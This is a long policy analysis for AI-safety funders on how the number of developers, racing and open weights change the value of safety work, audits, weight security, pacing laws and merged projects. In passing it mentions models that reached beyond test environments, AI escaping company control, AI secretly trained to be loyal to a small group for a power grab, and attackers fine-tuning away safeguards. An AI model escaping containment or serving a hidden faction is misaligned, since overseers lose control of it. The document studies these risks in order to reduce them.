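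Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a longer delay for models able to automate AI research, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The delay also ends if the company has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider pausing but doesn't promise to.

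One executive defended February's change to Anthropic's safety policy by saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A funder should therefore assume that even a company that takes safety seriously will not delay for long when its rivals are close.

### Lost performance

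Some safety measures make a system slower, weaker or more expensive to run. These drawbacks are part of what many researchers call the "alignment tax". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* defines that tax as a burden of computing power and time that slows development.

OpenAI estimates that one such measure, its monitoring system, uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, though the figure varies a lot from task to task. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power than the detectors.

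How much a racing company can let safety measures slow it down depends on its lead. Suppose monitoring takes a tenth of the leader's computing power and slows its progress by a tenth. A rival that is two months behind and doesn't monitor would catch up in 20 months. If a different measure took half of the leader's computing power and slowed its progress by half, the rival would catch up in four months. The leader would drop the second measure long before the first, even if the second made its system much safer.

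Bostrom points out that a loss of performance may be temporary, because researchers may later find a method that is just as safe and more efficient. In a close race, funding engineers to make an existing method more efficient may therefore be better than funding the search for a safer but inefficient one.

Cost also determines whether a method spreads. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, predicts that competitors would adopt a cheap method for making AI safe, but that those racing hard would refuse an expensive one even if the leader gave it away. Anthropic's policy fits this prediction. The company will make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

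### How many developers have to adopt it

Suppose one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, and each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of adopting a measure. The chance that all of them adopt it is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of developers. The table also shows this chance for higher adoption rates.

| Chance that all adopt (%) | Three developers | Five developers | Ten developers |
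|---|---|---|---|
| Each adopts with probability 0.90 | 73 | 59 | 35 |
| Each adopts with probability 0.95 | 86 | 77 | 60 |
| Each adopts with probability 0.99 | 97 | 95 | 90 |

With ten developers, a funder can count on all of them using a safety measure only if each one is almost certain to adopt it. Persuading the last few to adopt it is then worth more than improving it for those who already use it.

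The arithmetic overstates the risk if carelessness only sometimes leads to disaster. If each of ten developers has a 10 percent chance of refusing the measure, and each refusal has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster, the total risk is 18 percent. Raising adoption from 90 to 95 percent lowers it to 10 percent. Partial adoption is useful in this case, even though at least one developer will probably refuse at 90 percent adoption.

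For some risks, only the conduct of the developer that finishes first matters. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, for example, only that developer can cause a disaster. If it has a 90 percent chance of adopting a safety measure, the measure protects the world 90 percent of the time, whether there are three developers or ten. The funder can concentrate on the developer most likely to finish first, if it can tell which one that is.

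Developers' decisions are seldom independent. If ten developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of adopting a safety measure, the chance that all ten adopted it would be 35 percent. Suppose instead that their decisions depend on how easy the measure is to use. There is an 80 percent chance that it turns out to be easy, and each developer then adopts it with a probability of 98 percent. If it is awkward, that probability falls to 58 percent. Each developer's overall chance of adopting it is still 90 percent, but the chance that all ten do so rises to 65 percent. When the measure is awkward, however, about four of the ten refuse it. Such clustered refusals would be worse than scattered ones if a few careful developers could contain one careless one.

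Companies' policies also link their decisions. Anthropic will match strong safeguards when all its closest competitors have them, so it is likely to adopt a measure that the other leading companies have adopted. OpenAI's clause about rivals without comparable safeguards could similarly lead it to weaken its own safeguards after a rival does. A rule common to all the companies links their decisions more firmly than these policies do.

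### Reach

The last test is whether a measure still works once someone else has the weights and can change them. A private copy lacks the provider's filters and monitoring. Every copy keeps the effects of training to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever has the copy can undo them with further training. Software repair and disease surveillance pass this test easily.

Theft raises the same problem as open release. Anthropic's policy treats model theft and misuse as two routes to the same catastrophe, because a thief can also remove the safeguards. A measure that fails the test of reach is therefore no more reliable than the security around the weights.

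### Work inside the companies

Low-overhead training and testing methods do well on the first three tests. OpenAI now requires its monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, so an overhead of 20 percent has not prevented adoption there. Bengio and colleagues find that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that little evidence exists on how well these work in the long run. Funders could pay to gather that evidence, which would also help show which measures developers can safely drop.

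In a race, developers may use part of the gain in safety to go faster, which in Gan's model cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the gain. The methods that require the fewest resources also may not work on much more capable systems.

A safety team at a leading company can intervene in the company's work in ways that outsiders can't. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of concerns that its own researchers had raised. An outside researcher might never have seen the model.

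A safety team at one developer covers only that developer. Suppose each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a superb team could remove that chance at one of them. The total risk would fall from 27 to 19 percent with three developers, but only from 65 to 61 percent with ten. The team would reduce risk far more if its employer is likely to be first and only the first developer's conduct matters, or if the team publishes methods that other companies use.

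### Outside audits and standards

An audit affects every developer that must submit to it, so it can solve the problem of adoption in a way that a team at one company can't. Companies have begun to accept audits in principle. Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to review its risk reports, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. OpenAI supports two California bills, one to create a system of independent safety assessments and the other to set standards for AI auditors.

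Auditors also need something definite to check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, though it acknowledges that these will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the first check, which would concern how well people can monitor a model. Funding technical work to define that check might achieve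 more than training auditors before the check exists.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model and the firms that build products on it. Audits and fines increase investment in safety without extra public money, but they reduce the firms' profits and may slow the use of AI. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, but they have to be funded. Firms in the model want safety because faults cost them money, so the model is a better guide to everyday failures than to catastrophes.

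Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. A 30-day review that had to finish before release would use up half of a two-month lead. A racing developer would accept the delay more readily if its rivals had to wait too.

### Protecting weights from theft

For models that could automate AI research or help experts create new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. That level is meant to withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic has not promised that it will reach this level regardless of what others do, but it has committed to ambitious security research projects.

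The cost of security is hard to estimate. OpenAI says that securing its research environments has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company mainly wanted to stop its models from escaping, but some of the same controls, such as isolating networks and giving fewer people and programs permanent access, also make theft harder.

Protecting model weights from theft is less valuable when open models are close behind. If an open model will have the same abilities in six months, keeping a criminal from stealing the closed one delays the criminal by at most six months. If a developer publishes its best weights, protecting them is pointless. Protection is most valuable when a few closed developers have a long lead over everyone else and all of them protect their weights, because a thief can target the least secure developer.

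The setting also affects how much security developers need. Anthropic says companies should defend their weights against the strongest attackers that are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats, so rivals that hold back together could need less security than rivals that race, provided they were right to trust each other.

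### Safeguards in open-weight models

A developer can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, or leave dangerous material out of its training data. The second approach is harder to undo because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Neither is secure against an expert with enough data and computing power.

Imperfect safeguards could still help if few people were able to remove them. Suppose 1,000 people would try to misuse a model, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 10 percent. If only 50 of them can remove the safeguards, the risk falls to 0.5 percent. But those 50 are probably the most capable attackers, so the benefit would be smaller than this. It would disappear if one of them posted the altered model online for the other 950.

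Safeguards in the weights are more reliable against accidents, because most users have no reason to remove them. Concordia AI's shutdown test suggests that the provider's filters were preventing behaviour that the DeepSeek model's training had not prevented. People who run the model themselves may leave out the filters without meaning any harm, so training that prevented the behaviour would protect them.

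Before releasing a model's weights, developers could also test how easily an attacker can remove its safeguards, much as OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse. The test is useful only if the developer is willing to keep the weights private when the result is bad.

### Defences for society

Software repair and disease surveillance don't depend on any AI developer's cooperation, and they work against open, stolen and closed models alike. But a published software fix can help attackers until people install it, as Epoch AI's Firefox finding showed, so funders should pay for faster installation as well as for finding flaws.

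Defenders can gain time when a closed developer finds a danger first, as they did in April with Claude Mythos Preview. With open models some months behind, that head start may be long enough to fix the most important software, but hardly enough to replace old equipment in hospitals or power stations.

The companies have so far offered mostly plans for dealing with biological threats. Anthropic's policy commits it to identify the most worrying ways of creating new weapons and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them early. OpenAI supports a Californian bill on AI-enabled biological threats. Neither step detects outbreaks, and governments and charities still have to pay for the laboratories, sampling and staff that detection requires.

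Defence may also be much harder than attack. Bostrom gives the example of a harmful microbe that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. Surveillance would warn of such a microbe but couldn't stop it without vaccines, protective equipment or cleaner indoor air, so a funder should judge these measures together.

### Interventions and settings

The table rates how much a well-run project of each kind would reduce the risk of catastrophe, before considering its cost. The ratings are judgements based on the four tests. In every column except the third, the best models' weights are private and weaker open models exist.

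| Safety work | Few developers, holding back | Few developers, racing | Many developers, racing, with open models | One merged project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap training and testing methods | High | High | Medium, because some developers won't use them | High |
| Slow or costly methods | High | Low | Low | High if no rival is close |
| Safety team at one leading company | Medium | Medium, but uncertain | Low | High if managers listen to it |
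| Outside audits and standards | High | Medium if compulsory, low if voluntary | Low | Uncertain |
| Protection of weights against theft | Medium | High, but disputed | Low | High |
| Safeguards in open-weight models | Low | Low | Medium, but disputed | Low |
| Software repair and disease surveillance | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |

For a merged project, the safety team is the project's own. Defences for society are rated at least medium in every column because older open models will remain available whatever the leading developers do. They are rated below high in three columns because they protect less against a loss of control inside a company than against misuse. Better-protected computers would make it harder for an escaped AI to spread, but they wouldn't prevent the escape.

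### The less certain ratings

The rating for a safety team in a race between a few developers depends on whether one careful company can protect everyone. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, found no agreement on this. Adam Gleave considered it an open question whether a reasonably careful company would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Another expert suggested that if the first five or so very capable systems were safe, they might be able to stop an unsafe sixth, but Daniel Filan doubted this. The rating should be high if the optimists are right, because a safety team at the leading developer helps create the systems that protect everyone else. If they are wrong, it should be low whenever several developers are close to the frontier.

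The same interviews show why safeguards in open models are hard to rate. Four experts emphasised the reckless development of companies' private models, while one was more worried about the misuse of open ones. Open models were much weaker then, so the balance of opinion may have changed. Someone who thinks the main danger is a leading company losing control of its newest system should rate open-model safeguards lower and work inside companies higher.

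The value of protection against theft is disputed because weak security can let leading developers slow down without losing much of their lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a case in which American companies cooperate but have poor security, and Chinese developers advance mainly by using leaked American models and methods. If the American companies slow down early, there is less to leak, so the Chinese developers slow down too and the American lead barely shrinks. With good security, the American companies would have a longer lead, but a pause would gradually use it up.

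This is a weak reason to leave models unprotected. The argument holds only if the American companies, which are now racing, cooperate and Chinese developers can't advance quickly by themselves. Leaving models unprotected also gives criminals and other states access to whatever the leaders have built. Security work should still be rated high in a race, though a funder who expects the leaders to slow down together has less reason to put it first.

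Opinions differ most on a merged project. A safety measure with a 90 percent chance of adoption by any one developer has only a 73 percent chance of adoption by all three if three separate developers decide independently, whereas a merged project makes a single decision. But if the merged project chooses wrongly, no other developer can make a better choice. Bostrom adds that AI systems from a single developer may be more alike, and so more likely to share a failure of control.

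*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which draws on expert interviews, considers a project under direct government control. It concludes that a project without enough caution and security could do more damage to national security than the present arrangement. The value of audits is especially hard to judge here, because an independent inspector would be the only outside check on the project, but a government that regarded the work as a military secret might not let one in.

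Slow and costly methods rate low in a race because developers won't use them while it lasts. But they can take years to develop, and if governments did secure a long pause, the research would have to start from nothing unless someone had already funded it. A small amount of early work on them can therefore be worthwhile even during a race, if there is a fair chance that the race will end in time for developers to use them.

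## Trying to change the setting

A funder can try to change the setting instead of adapting to it, for example by reducing the number of developers or getting them to slow down. This would affect the whole industry, so even a small chance of success can be worth funding. But an attempt that only partly succeeds can leave developers racing harder than before.

### Merging the Western developers

Consolidation is a fall in the number of separate developers through merger, failure or government action. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider an extreme form in which the US government merges all the Western AGI projects or closes all but the leading one.

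A single project would have no Western rival. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition also does some good, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety work to appear responsible.

In Gan's model, a developer with no rivals has nobody to overtake and bears all the risk created by its own speed. It therefore chooses the pace that a common rule would set, and the probability of catastrophe is 6 percent, compared with 75 percent with three developers. But an American merger would leave out the Chinese developers. The table assumes that one Chinese developer is as strong as each of three American ones, so merging the Americans reduces the number of developers from four to two. It uses the same values as before for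 both models.

| Probability of catastrophe (%) | Four developers | Two developers |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | 81 | 53 |
| Polborn | 35 | 42 |

In Polborn's model, extra competitors reduce recklessness, so a merger that leaves one strong rival outside would increase the risk. Neither model accounts for Chinese developers being months behind American ones.

The effect on China's behaviour is just as uncertain. Pooling American computing power could lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down at the most dangerous moment and still stay ahead. But China might merge its own developers in response, and might do it more efficiently than the United States. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

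A merged project would probably have better security, because it would have fewer systems to protect and more government help. But it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought expects the better security to stop weaker thieves more reliably than it stops China, which has the skills to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so.

Forethought's main worry is concentration of power. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial need to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also work so closely with the US government that neither could easily check the other. A small group might secretly train the AI to be loyal to them and then use it to seize power. The government could give the project independent overseers, or let many companies sell access to the project's models. But these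 safeguards would be policies, which a very powerful project might later ignore.

Forethought concludes that the overall effect of a merger is very unclear but probably harmful, because it would concentrate power. Some critics reply that every extra project adds another chance of disaster. If each of three projects has an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one of them does. A merged project would then be safer even if it were twice as likely to lose control as any one of the three. The argument is weaker if the projects would probably fail for the same reason, because three projects would then be little more dangerous than one.

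Much of this disagreement depends on which disaster is more likely, developers losing control of their AI or someone using it to seize power. A would-be dictator needs an AI that obeys, so people who expect developers to lose control have less reason to worry about who owns the systems. If they instead expect AI to do as its owners want, they have more reason to worry about power and to oppose a merger.

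A merger is most feasible in a setting like today's, with a few leading developers all under one government's jurisdiction. It would achieve much less if several groups near the frontier published their models' weights. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that a government could instead limit the number of competitors and give the remaining ones extra resources, so that they could pursue both safety and speed.

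If a government did merge the developers, the project's design would matter a lot. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends response plans for internal power grabs and stolen weights, and board-approved limits on AI systems' authority over research. A funder can pay for this kind of design work without supporting a merger.

### An international project

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a plan meant to keep the benefits of a single project without letting one country control it. The plan is based on Intelsat, an organisation that several countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training runs of more than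 10^27 operations outside the project unless the project approved them and could check that the resulting AI would not automate much AI research.

The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds. The other eight founders would share 15 percent, bringing the founders' total to 67 percent, just enough for a major decision. If one of those eight with an average share refused, the United States would need votes from countries that joined later. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down.

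The United States already has the three leading developers, so it has little obvious reason to share control. In return it would get money, talent and a secure supply of chips. Other countries could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Such threats would be more believable if governments expected superintelligence soon, which Forethought considers the less likely case. The plan is therefore more useful as preparation for a sudden change in political opinion than as a proposal for the present setting. It is also unclear whether the plan would be better than well-regulated private development, partly because it could be bureaucratic and would still concentrate power.

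The project could backfire if excluded countries saw it as a threat. China could join later, and non-members that obeyed the limit would receive a share of the profits. A country that broke the limit would lose access to all AI-related trade, which could push it to steal the project's models or build its own faster.

Even a country that obeyed might fear what the project's members would do with superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to overpower them. The country could make sacrifices that render the promise more believable, or take steps that would make such an attack difficult or impossible. Allowing other countries to shut down American data centres might be one such step.

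*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, from RAND, gives a reason to doubt that promises would be enough. In its simplest model, the United States and China would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. The possibility of decisive new weapons or a pre-emptive strike makes the contest even less stable. These results depend on the paper's assumed payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh, who think their model might also apply to the two countries, found conditions under which both sides hold back.

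### One company slowing down alone

A company can slow down without waiting for a government, but Gan finds that this achieves much less than a rule that applies to every developer. In the table, three developers start by spending 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. One of them then cuts its share, and its rivals adjust.

| Restrained developer's research share (%) | Rivals' research share (%) | Risk if it slows alone (%) | Risk if all three adopt its share (%) |
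|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 35 | 57 | 6 |
| 5 | 44 | 65 | 40 |
| 10 | 46 | 68 | 52 |

Even a developer that nearly stops reduces the risk by only 27 percent as much as the same limit would if it applied to all three developers. Most of that reduction comes from making its own system safer. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent, so their response accounts for only the last 4 points. By Gan's formulas, the restrained developer's chance of winning the commercial prize also falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent.

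The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives more reason for hope. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Rivals also slow down in Gan's main result, but the response is small and depends on the size of the prize.

Part of the difference probably comes from what developers do with the resources they stop spending on speed. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, developers spend those resources on safety, so a rival under less pressure becomes safer as well as slower. In Gan's model, each developer spends a fixed share on safety, and any computing power the developer takes from capability research goes to customers.

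The effect of one developer's caution also depends on how much a small advantage counts. Armstrong and colleagues' model is an extreme case, because the slightly less careful of two equally capable developers wins. If both know they are equally capable, both drop their safety level to zero. If one then binds itself to a safety level of 0.9, the other can win with a level just below 0.9, so the chance of disaster falls from 100 percent to about 10 percent. The first developer loses the race but is still better off, unless it minds losing as much as a disaster. In Gan's model, a small lead only slightly improves a developer's odds, so one developer's caution changes its rivals' choices much less.

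When one developer slows down a little, its rivals can speed up. They are now more likely to win, so another month's lead adds more to their chance of winning, but they also have more to lose in a catastrophe. In Gan's model with N developers, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a developer is worth without it. With two developers, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be more than three times that worth, and with five, more than 15 times. Restraint by one company is therefore most promising when it has only one serious rival.

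Recent experience is not encouraging. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's pause in August, though it had only two weeks to respond. Restraint can also backfire in a close race if the careful company loses influence to a less careful one.

### A public project that puts safety first

A government could also enter the race itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project prioritizing safety over speed could make private developers more cautious and offer a safer route to AGI.

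The earlier example of developers that race at an expected loss suggests one way this could work. In that example, winning is worth −20 and losing to an equally unsafe rival is worth −60. If a developer could instead lose to a public project with only a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, it would expect −10, which is better than winning. But the public project might not beat the other private rivals, so the developer would give up a certain win only if the project had more than an 80 percent chance of beating them.

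A weak public project would therefore not reassure anyone. A strong one would need about as much computing power as the leading companies have, which few governments could afford. UChicago Harris writes that Switzerland is advancing a similar model, but no Swiss developer is among today's leaders. The United States could afford a strong project more easily than most countries, but its official policy is to win the race.

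That policy is also the main way a public project could backfire. If politicians told the project to go as fast as its rivals, it would become another racing developer and, in Gan's model, raise the risk. It might also hire safety researchers away from companies that still need them. A government should therefore decide how to protect the project's priorities before it pays for the data centres.

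### Agreements on pace

In 2026, people at the leading companies asked for limits that would bind everyone. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). An employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July, and senior executives signed it (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

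The statement's signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. This is less than the statement's title might suggest because, as thezvi points out, they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

Amodei, who opposes a general pause, went further in September by calling for slower development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed laws to slow it. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version of this delay.

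Gan's model gives a rough idea of what such delays might achieve. A common rule that delayed all three developers by about four months would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent. The best rule that delayed them by no more than 12 months would lower it to 47 percent. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would lower it by less than either rule, but if a law required a wait before each new generation of models, the waits could add up to a long delay.

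*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, sets out a more direct way to limit risk. In the regime that Gan describes, independent assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it. The forecasters judge that this would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Unlike a fixed delay, a cap doesn't make a company wait needlessly if it finds a faster way to make its models safe. But the assessors would have to estimate the risk from systems that nobody fully understands, and the companies would have a strong interest in a low estimate.

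Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry's leaders would use regulation to protect themselves.

This charge is partly true. If outside testing and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million. A common speed limit also tends to keep companies in their current order, which benefits whichever is ahead. Lawmakers could avoid much of the cost problem by exempting developers far from the frontier. The leader's advantage is harder to avoid, because a rule that let followers catch up would have to let them go faster than the leader.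 A rule that benefits a company can also make everyone safer, so the leaders' interest in a limit is a reason to examine its details carefully, but not enough to reject it.

Developers can't easily replace a law with an agreement among themselves. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down would not last, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. Competitors that meet to set standards may also break competition law. Gan suggests that regulators should distinguish agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

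A binding national limit is most feasible when there are only a few developers and the government is willing to enforce it. The United States could impose one on today's three leading developers. But if the limit were strict and lasted for years, Chinese developers could catch up, and American politicians might then abandon it and push the companies to recover the lost time.

### What inspectors would have to check

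A speed limit gives each developer a reason to cheat. If they all obey, none gets ahead, so even a small secret advance improves a developer's odds of winning.

The strictest limits are the hardest to enforce. In Gan's model, under the common rule that is best for the developers, each uses only 0.06 percent of its computing power for capability research. By the model's formulas, a developer that secretly used 1 percent would finish about 23 months before the others, and its chance of winning would rise from 33 to 74 percent. Inspectors would have to find that 1 percent among all the work the developer was doing for its customers.

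A milder rule is easier to police. The best rule with a maximum delay of 12 months allows each developer to spend 7.7 percent. A developer that secretly spent one percentage point more would gain less than a month and raise its chance of winning by less than two percentage points. Governments could therefore start with a mild limit and tighten it as inspection improves.

Inspectors would need to know where each company's advanced chips are, including chips that it rents or keeps abroad. They would also need to see how the company divides its computing power between customers and research, and what its unreleased models can do. A limit on computing power alone would not account for better methods, since a company that learned to train models twice as efficiently could go faster on the same chips.

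Amodei's proposed wait would be hard to check because the same model may write code for ordinary products and for AI research. Inspectors would have to determine which work helped build the next model. They would also need a definition of "much stronger" that companies couldn't get around by releasing several small improvements.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a dedicated project to develop ways of verifying international agreements, including controls built into AI chips. Researchers can start this work in almost any setting, and it would also help with a purely national limit. But whoever controlled such chips might be able to use them for surveillance or to switch off a rival's computers, so designers would have to give countries a way to check what the controls can do.

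### Audits without a speed limit

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is the broadest agreement so far, but it sets no limit on speed. Five of the companies develop their own AI models near the frontier or recently did, and the sixth, Nvidia, is mainly a chip company. No Chinese developer signed.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should have:

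- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the faults they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also tests the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure the company acts on them

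The controls should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Three of the signatories had already disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. The accord has no penalties. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

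Gan's model suggests why the accord would not slow the race even if every developer complied fully. Each developer could still choose how much computing power to use for capability research, and the contest and the hazard externality would push it as hard as before to use more. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this.

The accord could still reduce risk by improving safety work, although it doesn't require any particular amount of it. In Gan's model, though, developers would cancel part of the gain by going faster. The model leaves out what auditors might do if they found a serious fault, such as persuading a board to delay a release.

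The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some after meeting the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

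The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the companies will also "aim" to hold a first meeting of an independent board committee by then. These promises are easier to check than the original ones, but they remain voluntary. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date without completing an audit.

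An accord of this kind is feasible even in a race because it puts little burden on the companies and doesn't require them to trust each other on speed. It could help prepare for a binding limit, since auditors already working inside the companies would be well placed to check compliance. But it could also make such a limit less likely. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Congress accepts Sacks's view, it might not impose a limit, and the companies could keep racing while passing their audits.

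## Choosing when the setting is uncertain

A funder usually has to commit money before it knows how many developers there will be or whether they will race. For each option, it can still estimate how much the risk would fall in every plausible setting, multiply each reduction by the probability of that setting, and add the results to get the option's expected value.

### An invented example

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a few developers will hold back together, a 40 percent chance that a few will race, a 30 percent chance that many will race while open models are close behind, and a 10 percent chance of one merged project. It could spend its budget on a cheap safety method that any developer can use, on verification for a common rule, on a safety team at the leading company, or on public defences such as software repair and disease surveillance.

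The table shows how many percentage points each option would take off the probability of catastrophe if it got the whole budget. All the numbers in this example, including the probabilities, are invented.

| Option | Few, holding back (20%) | Few, racing (40%) | Many, racing, open models (30%) | One merged project (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap method | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.35 |
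| Verification | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Safety team | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Public defences | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 2.1 |

For the cheap method, the calculation is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 2.35.

The cheap method has the highest expected value, although in every setting some other option does at least as well. The cheap method does fairly well in all of them, and its worst result, 1.5 points, is better than any alternative's worst. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise decision-makers to prioritize spending that keeps its value across many futures. Their examples for governments include technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems.

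The cheap method leads only narrowly. Verification would come first if it lowered the risk by 3.4 points instead of 3 when a few developers race. Nobody can estimate such effects to within half a point, so the calculation is more useful for ruling out poor options than for ranking good ones.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) addresses a different uncertainty, the date when AI will fully automate AI research. It recommends weighing the same two things, how likely each date is and how much impact someone could have if that date were right. It estimates only the impact, which depends on what the person has to offer. Forethought suggests that researchers who can start now may have most impact if the date is early, while money may have more impact if the date is later, because there is more time to hire people and start projects. A researcher and a foundation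 should therefore fill in different tables.

Forethought also points out that avoiding catastrophe is worth more in some futures than in others. Someone who fears that a merged project would concentrate power among very few people might count each point of risk removed in that future as half a point. The safety team's expected value would then fall from 1.75 to 1.55.

### What it is worth to know the setting

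A funder that knew the setting in advance could choose the best option for it. It would pick verification if a few developers were going to hold back, verification or the cheap method if a few were going to race, public defences if there were going to be many, and the safety team if there was going to be a merged project. The expected value of choosing this way is:

0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.6

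Knowing the setting is therefore worth 3.6 − 2.35, or 1.25 points. Decision theorists call this the value of information. If every dollar reduced the risk by the same amount, the funder could spend up to about a third of its budget on finding out the setting and still reduce the risk more than it would by choosing without knowing.

Most of that value comes from learning whether many developers will race with open models close behind. A funder that knew only this would choose public defences if they will and verification if they won't, with an expected value of 3.25, so knowing it is worth 0.9 points. Learning only whether there will be a merged project is worth 0.25 points.

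Real research is less reliable. A study of the question about many developers that gave the right answer 80 percent of the time, whichever answer was true, would be worth about 0.46 points, so the funder should pay no more than about a sixth of its budget for it. If the funder would choose the cheap method whatever a study found, that study would be worth nothing for this decision.

Small changes in the probabilities can change the choice. Moving about 7 percentage points from "few, racing" to "many, racing" makes public defences the best option. If the other three settings keep their relative odds, the cheap method is best when the chance of many racing developers is between about 22 and 38 percent. Verification is best below that range, and public defences are best above it. The safety team is best only if the chance of a merged project rises above about 27 percent.

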